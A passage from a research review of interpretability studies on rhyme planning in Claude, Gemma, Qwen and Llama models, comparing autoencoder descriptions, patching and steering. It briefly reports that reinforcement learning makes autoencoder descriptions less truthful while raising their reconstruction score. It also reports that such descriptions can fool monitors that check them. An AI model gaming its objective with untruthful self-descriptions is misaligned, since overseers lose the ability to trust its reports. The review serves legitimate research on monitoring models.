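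The paper's answer comes from a different experiment, in which a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions. They repeated this ten times. Steering with these vectors produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

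A general boost to the word "penalty" can't easily explain a switch from even to odd numbers, so an edited description can apparently change more than the words it mentions. This makes the planning account of the couplet more credible but doesn't test it. The number experiment is also fragile, because the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

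The main objection to the method is that a description can be false and still lead to an accurate reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows this on Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and warm-started another on false statements that Claude wrote about each text. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the descriptions of 1,000 new texts, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

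| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After full training, the second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's statements less truthful while improving its reconstructions.

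The reconstructor may need only a few correct details. Even when Claude wrote falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. In the post on Gemma 3 12B, deleting the final paragraph, which describes the last token, harmed reconstruction far more than deleting the other two. False statements may also vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

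These percentages don't carry over directly to Opus 4.6. According to the Qwen researchers, 64 per cent of the claims in the Opus descriptions about a text's theme are right, compared with 28 per cent of those about names and 24 per cent of those about details. The claims are also scored against the text, which doesn't yet contain the planned word. A claim that "rabbit" came just before the line break would count as false, even if the verbalizer wrote it because it had detected a plan for that word.

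In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of one released autoencoder to judge which of two descriptions fit an activation better. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with a version of itself with one claim falsified, it scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance. An autoencoder like this could recognise a humorous couplet about an animal but be unreliable about which word will end it.

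### Why the edit matters more than the description

The verbalizer might also work out the rhyme by itself. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so if the newline activation contains only "carrot" and the sound of "grab it", the verbalizer may be able to infer "rabbit" from those. The same worry applies to probes, but a verbalizer is far better at filling in missing steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode.

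Šekrst and Geld argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. To show that, researchers need to change the activation and observe how the original model responds, because that response doesn't depend on how convincing the description is.

An arithmetic experiment shows that descriptions of a model's activations can predict its output even when editing them rarely changes that output. In *Trying to use NLAs to find out how Qwen 2.5 7B does …*, the author read descriptions of layer 20 activations while Qwen was multiplying numbers. The descriptions typically mentioned a different multiplication problem, but in 90.5 per cent of cases the result they gave contained the digit Qwen was about to write, in the same position. The author then changed that digit in the description,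 rebuilt the activation from the edited text and inserted it into Qwen. The model wrote the new digit only about 5 per cent of the time.

One reply, from someone in Anthropic's interpretability group, pointed out that layer 20 is too early. In patching experiments, the digit began to control the output only in layers 22 to 24. A linear probe at layer 20 was right 50.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that the verbalizer was doing some of the arithmetic. But it wasn't simply solving the problem afresh, because when Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description contained the same wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases and the correct digit in only one. A similar test for couplets would check whether descriptions at the line break predict a model's unusual or failed rhymes as well as its obvious ones.

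The reconstructor used in the causal test on Opus 4.6 can turn any text into a vector, so a researcher might get the same steering effect from two handwritten sentences, one about a poem ending in "mouse" and one about a poem ending in "rabbit". The couplet study doesn't report this comparison. *VERS* (2026), which uses edited descriptions to shorten models' reasoning, acknowledges that it didn't compare them with handwritten text either. If handwritten sentences worked equally well, the line break would still influence the ending, but the experiment would no longer show that the verbalizer had read a plan there.

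### The versions for open models

Other researchers could run these checks on open models. *NLA Models* (2026), a collection from the user kitft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a demonstration for the last two, with a ready-made poetry example. Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interface that lets researchers request up to 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a couplet experiment with any of these autoencoders.

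Gemma 3 27B is the obvious model to test first, because Ma and Rui could change its rhymes by patching the newline token. Its autoencoder reads layer 41, just above layers 30 to 40, where their steering worked well, so an edit might again fail because it was made at the wrong layer. Gemma 3 12B would make a good comparison, since patching its newline token never changed the rhyme. If the 12B model's verbalizer also described a planned rhyme word at the line break, that would strongly suggest that such descriptions can appear even when the model uses no such plan.

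## Why the studies disagree, and where they depart from the replacement-model account

The seven studies used different models and prompts, changed activations at different positions, and counted different things as a plan. The table covers only their experiments on rhyme.

| Study | Model | Method | Position tested | What was found there | Did the words in between adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
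| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | attribution graphs, then suppressing and inserting features | newline token, with one sweep over the whole prompt | features for a sound and for particular words, which control the ending | yes, in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B Instruct | search for features that promote "habit", then steering | every token before the rhyme | no feature that met both criteria | no |
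| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, base versions | inserting features, and patching in Gemma | every prompt token | a strong effect at the last token, almost none on the rhyme at the newline token | not tested in the main sweep, which left one word to write |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | attribution graphs, then swapping sound features | end of line one | sounds that control the rhyme in the larger models | little, apart from some short phrases |
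| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | steering with averages, regeneration test | last word of line one and newline token | steering works at the last word in every model, and clearly at the newline token in two sizes | yes, above chance in every model |
| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models | probes and patching | last word of line one and newline token | rhyme readable at the newline token in the largest models, but used only in Gemma 3 27B | not measured |
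| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, with a brief check on Claude 3.5 Haiku | steering with edited descriptions in Opus 4.6, replacing the activation in Haiku | newline token | the ending changes about half the time in Opus 4.6 and consistently in Haiku | unclear |

Two studies can disagree because their models work differently or because one method detects something the other misses. When results from the open models differ from the 2025 account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, it may also be because the replacement model misrepresents Haiku's network.

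### Three descriptions of Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues say that Gemma 2 2B improvises its rhyme, and Jacopin says that the model's newline token is inert. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, which would mean that Gemma 2 2B plans its rhymes and that a researcher can steer them. They don't mention the 2B size, so this applies their general claim to a model they don't name.

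Improvisation is consistent with an inert newline token. If Gemma looks up its rhyme near the end of the line, it needs no "habit" feature at the line break, and replacing the activations there should not change the rhyme. The two results come from different versions of the model, but this probably doesn't matter. Nainani and colleagues tested the base version on Python tasks that the Instruct version could solve. The base version also solved the tasks that took only improvisation, but it did worse on those that involved planning. If the Instruct version doesn't plan its rhymes, the base version is unlikely to.

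Steering at the first rhyme word is compatible with both results. It works much like editing the prompt, so a model that improvises would rhyme with the altered word.

The rest of the disagreement is mostly about definitions. Maar and colleagues count an early representation of any property of the later word, including its sound, as forward planning. Nainani and colleagues require a feature that represents the exact word and also changes the words leading up to it. A model that keeps the sound of "grab it" at the end of line one and uses it to find "habit" meets the first definition but not the second.

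In every model that Maar and colleagues tested, the second line led to its rhyme more often than expected by chance, but suppressing the "habit" features in Gemma 2 2B didn't change the middle of the line. Both results could hold for the same model if the middle of the line depends on the rhyme's sound or the poem's topic rather than on a stored word.

Jacopin's description of Gemma as committing early adds to the confusion, because "early" refers to layers, not positions in the text. Jacopin used the logit lens, which converts the vector at a middle layer into word scores as if it came from the last layer. Rhyme words appear at layer 14 and persist to layer 25, the last one. But a model could go through all those layers at the token just before the rhyme, after it has written the rest of the line, so this kind of commitment is compatible with improvisation.

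Jacopin also had Gemma write ten couplets with some of its layers skipped. Eight rhymed without layers 24 and 25, but none did without layers 22 to 25. Layers 22 and 23 may therefore be needed for rhyming, or the model may work badly without four of its last layers. The experiment is too small to support a firmer conclusion, since only two of ten couplets rhymed with no layers skipped. It also can't show at which word the model chooses the rhyme.

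### Two tests of backward planning in Qwen3

Qwen3 passes Maar and colleagues' regeneration test but fails Hanna and Ameisen's test. The regeneration test hides the first line, so the only clue to the rhyme is the wording of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering in place, so their test can detect preparation only if preparation helps a model that already has access to the rhyme.

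The same lines could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for illustration, that steering works in 40 of 100 couplets and has no effect in the other 60. In those 40, the model writes a second line that prepares for the new rhyme.

- **With steering left on:** in those 40 couplets, the model finds the new rhyme after either line, because the steering supplies it. In the other 60, it misses the rhyme after either line. The score is 40 per cent both times, and the preparation is invisible.
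- **With the first line removed and steering off:** say the 40 prepared lines lead to the new rhyme 15 per cent of the time and the other 60 do so 4 per cent of the time, which is the chance level. The average is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4 per cent, about twice chance.

Real steering doesn't divide couplets this neatly. For example, some of the steered lines matched only the vowel of the new rhyme, and better preparation might have made those rhymes exact. The null result is therefore still evidence against strong preparation, but it provides little evidence about weak preparation.

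Topic may also explain part of the positive result. It should affect Hanna and Ameisen's test less, because the features they swapped represent vowels and consonants.

The prompts also differ. Maar and colleagues gave the models plain text, with the words "A rhyming couplet:" above the first line. Hanna and Ameisen put the first line inside an instruction to write only the next line. If Qwen3 answered in its usual chat format, markup for a change of speaker separated the two lines, rather than a simple line break.

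Qwen3 most likely prepares its rhymes only weakly. The rhyme leaves some trace in the wording, but the trace makes little difference when the model can get the rhyme from the first line. To check this, a researcher could take the lines Hanna and Ameisen produced by swapping sounds, remove the first line, turn the steering off and have the model fill in the last word again.

### A second model that uses the newline token

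Ma and Rui report that only Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme information at its newline token. This is true of the 14 models they tested, but they did not test any Gemma 2 models. Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B by steering at that token, so at least two open models appear to use it.

Nobody seems to have patched the newline token in Gemma 2 9B. Patching would probably work there, because both methods gave the same result on each of the three models Ma and Rui tested. A feature for "-ight" words is also active at the newline token in Gemma 2 9B without steering, so the effect probably doesn't come only from the added vector.

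The second model makes the role of size harder to state. Ma and Rui suggest that a planning site at the newline token emerges at a specific scale and in a specific architecture. Within each generation of Gemma, the evidence favours the larger models. Gemma 2 9B uses the token but Gemma 2 2B doesn't, and Gemma 3 27B uses it but Gemma 3 12B doesn't. However, Gemma 3 12B is larger than Gemma 2 9B, so no single size threshold fits both generations. No Qwen or Llama model shows a clear effect, so how Google designs or trains its models probably matters too.

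Maar and colleagues also leave open whether the two Gemma models do well on the planning measures partly because they use the newline token. When they blocked attention to that token in Gemma 3 27B, the model still planned well, so any contribution in that model is probably modest.

### Where the rhyme sits

In the 2025 account, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its candidate rhymes at the newline token. Most of the open models seem to rely on the first rhyme word instead.

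A real difference between models best explains the disagreement about rhyme, because a single method gives both answers. Patching the newline token changes the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but has almost no effect in the other 13 models. If the method were too weak, it should have failed in Gemma 3 27B as well. Very different models can still work alike on other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for two-step questions, such as the one about Dallas and the capital of Texas, look similar in Gemma 2 2B and Claude.

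The replacement model is probably right about the location, because the most important tests changed Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who mainly studied Opus 4.6, also changed the ending of the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing the activation at the newline token, without using transcoders.

It is uncertain whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses only the newline token. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use both the newline token and the first rhyme word while they write the second line. Lindsey and colleagues' graph includes sound features on "it", the last word of line one, and their position sweep covered that token, so Maar and colleagues slightly overstate when they say that activations there were not analysed. But the sweep inserted the word "green", and the experiments that changed a rhyme sound did so at the newline token. None of these tests would have shown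 whether the sound on "it" also influences the ending directly. Blocking attention to "grab it" while the model writes line two, as Maar and colleagues did with the first rhyme word in Gemma 3 27B, would show whether the newline token is enough.

### A word or a sound

At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for both a sound and particular words, and suppressing "rabbit" leaves "habit" in place. The open models show much more evidence of a stored sound than of a stored word.

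The methods could account for much of this gap. A vector averaged over a whole rhyme family mostly cancels out the individual words, and patching moves a word and its sound together. Only the attempt to steer between "night" and "light" tested for a particular word at the newline token in a model that uses that token. The effect was small in Gemma 2 9B and larger in Gemma 3 27B, so Gemma 3 27B could resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku more closely than its other results suggest.

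Hanna and Ameisen's graphs for Qwen3 could have shown features for particular words, but they found such features in only a few couplets, close to the rhyme. This looks like a real difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, each graph includes only the 7,500 most influential features, so a weak feature for a word could have been left out, and the transcoders may never have learned features for some words.

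The choice of couplet may matter as much as the model, since so few words rhyme with "grab it", which ends the first line of the carrot couplet. None of the seven studies reports testing that couplet on Gemma 2 9B or Gemma 3 27B, which would be the fairest comparison with Claude.

### How the rhyme reaches the end of the line

In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, edges connect the "rabbit" features on the newline token to the "say 'rabbit'" features on "starving". The studies of open models describe attention heads that attend to the end of line one. Both could describe the same process. Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so any edge from one token to another has to pass through them.

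Ameisen and colleagues calculate an edge by adding up every direct path between two features, including those through attention heads. If a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 2, and two heads carry it to "starving" with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the edge is 2 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2. The graph shows this total but not each head's contribution.

Studies of open models supply some of the missing detail. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui found five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the first rhyme word to the newline token. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that read the rhyme from both the first rhyme word and the newline token during the second line. Nobody has traced the rhyme's whole route through one model.

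The models may still differ in timing. Qwen3 mostly looks back when the line is nearly over, and the two heads in Gemma 2 9B usually affect the next word only late in the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for "like" shows "rabbit" features on the newline token already having an effect at "was", the third word of the line. That graph covers one word of one poem, so it can't show whether Claude usually uses the rhyme this early.

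### The words before the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku changed "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" when "rabbit" was unavailable. The clearest examples from open models show smaller changes. In Gemma 2 9B, steering changes the wording two or three words before the rhyme, and in Qwen3 a feature for "night" can produce the phrase "in the night".

Claude may well plan more than these models, but the studies also measured different things. The evidence from Claude consists mostly of individual lines and of endings that the researchers inserted. Maar and colleagues' unsteered regeneration rates are averages over thousands of couplets, including ones that failed to rhyme. Selected examples nearly always look more impressive than such an average.

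None of the seven studies ran the unsteered regeneration test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the test needs only a model's text, not its weights. A score far above those of the open models would have been good evidence that Claude prepares its lines more thoroughly than they do. A similar score would have suggested that the gap comes mainly from the choice of examples.

### Testing the replacement model itself

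Studies of other models cannot show that the replacement model misdescribes Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude may use its newline token even if Llama doesn't. To test the replacement model, researchers need to build a graph and run an experiment without transcoders on the same network, preferably with the same prompts.

The only such experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is the brief check that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran alongside their work on Opus 4.6. It supports the claimed location of the plan but doesn't test the chain from a sound to candidate words, and it comes from the same company as the graph.

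The Qwen3 results allow a more independent comparison. Hanna and Ameisen traced graphs for five model sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, and Ma and Rui patched the same five. Both studies point to the end of line one rather than the newline token, although they used different prompts and neither was designed to check the other.

This agreement is weaker evidence about the Claude graph than it might be, because the Qwen3 graphs use per-layer transcoders and the Claude graph uses a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds on a prompt where the model must name Copenhagen's country after seeing Zagreb paired with Croatia. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features at layer 1. The average path was 3.7 steps long in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer one.

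Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the network, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the mechanism. The "it" sound and the word "rabbit" could strengthen each other in the same way without the Claude graph showing it. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, since in Ameisen and colleagues' tests larger dictionaries tended to match the network's response to changes slightly less well.

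Hanna and Ameisen used a technique that can reveal such missing steps. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". For ten Chinese sentences, Qwen3's graphs contained features for the coming noun and for measure words in general, but often none for the particular measure word. The researchers replaced one sentence's noun features with another's and checked whether the measure word changed to match.

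When the later layers could respond to the change, the success rate rose with model size from 20 to 52.2 per cent. When the researchers blocked those responses, so that the noun features could act only directly, the effect was about half as large. Some of the influence therefore passes through later MLP layers, possibly via features the transcoders missed. The same comparison on a couplet could show whether a planned word affects the ending through steps missing from the graph.

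The remaining studies don't test a replacement model. Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, and Jacopin used features from cross-layer transcoders but didn't trace graphs. Maar and colleagues mainly changed activations directly and had no graph to compare.

### A graph and a patch on the same couplet

Gemma 3 27B is now the best model for a direct comparison. Ma and Rui avoided transcoders partly because training them takes so much computing power, and Hanna and Ameisen said that comparing model families was hard because similarly capable models lacked transcoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27B. Researchers can therefore trace a graph for the "fright" line and patch the same line in the same model, which none of the seven studies has done.

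To match the patching results, the graph should lead from the second rhyme word back to features on the newline token above layer 30, and from there to "fright". If it led straight to "fright", it would be missing a route that patching has shown can control the rhyme. The features on the newline token would also show whether Gemma stores an "-ight" sound or a word such as "night". If suppressing "night" there made the model write "light" instead, Gemma would be doing much the same as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit".

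Gemma 3 12B would serve as a control, because patching its newline token never changed the rhyme. If its graph also showed a strong plan at the line break, the method could be producing plans that the network doesn't use. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku would then need closer examination.
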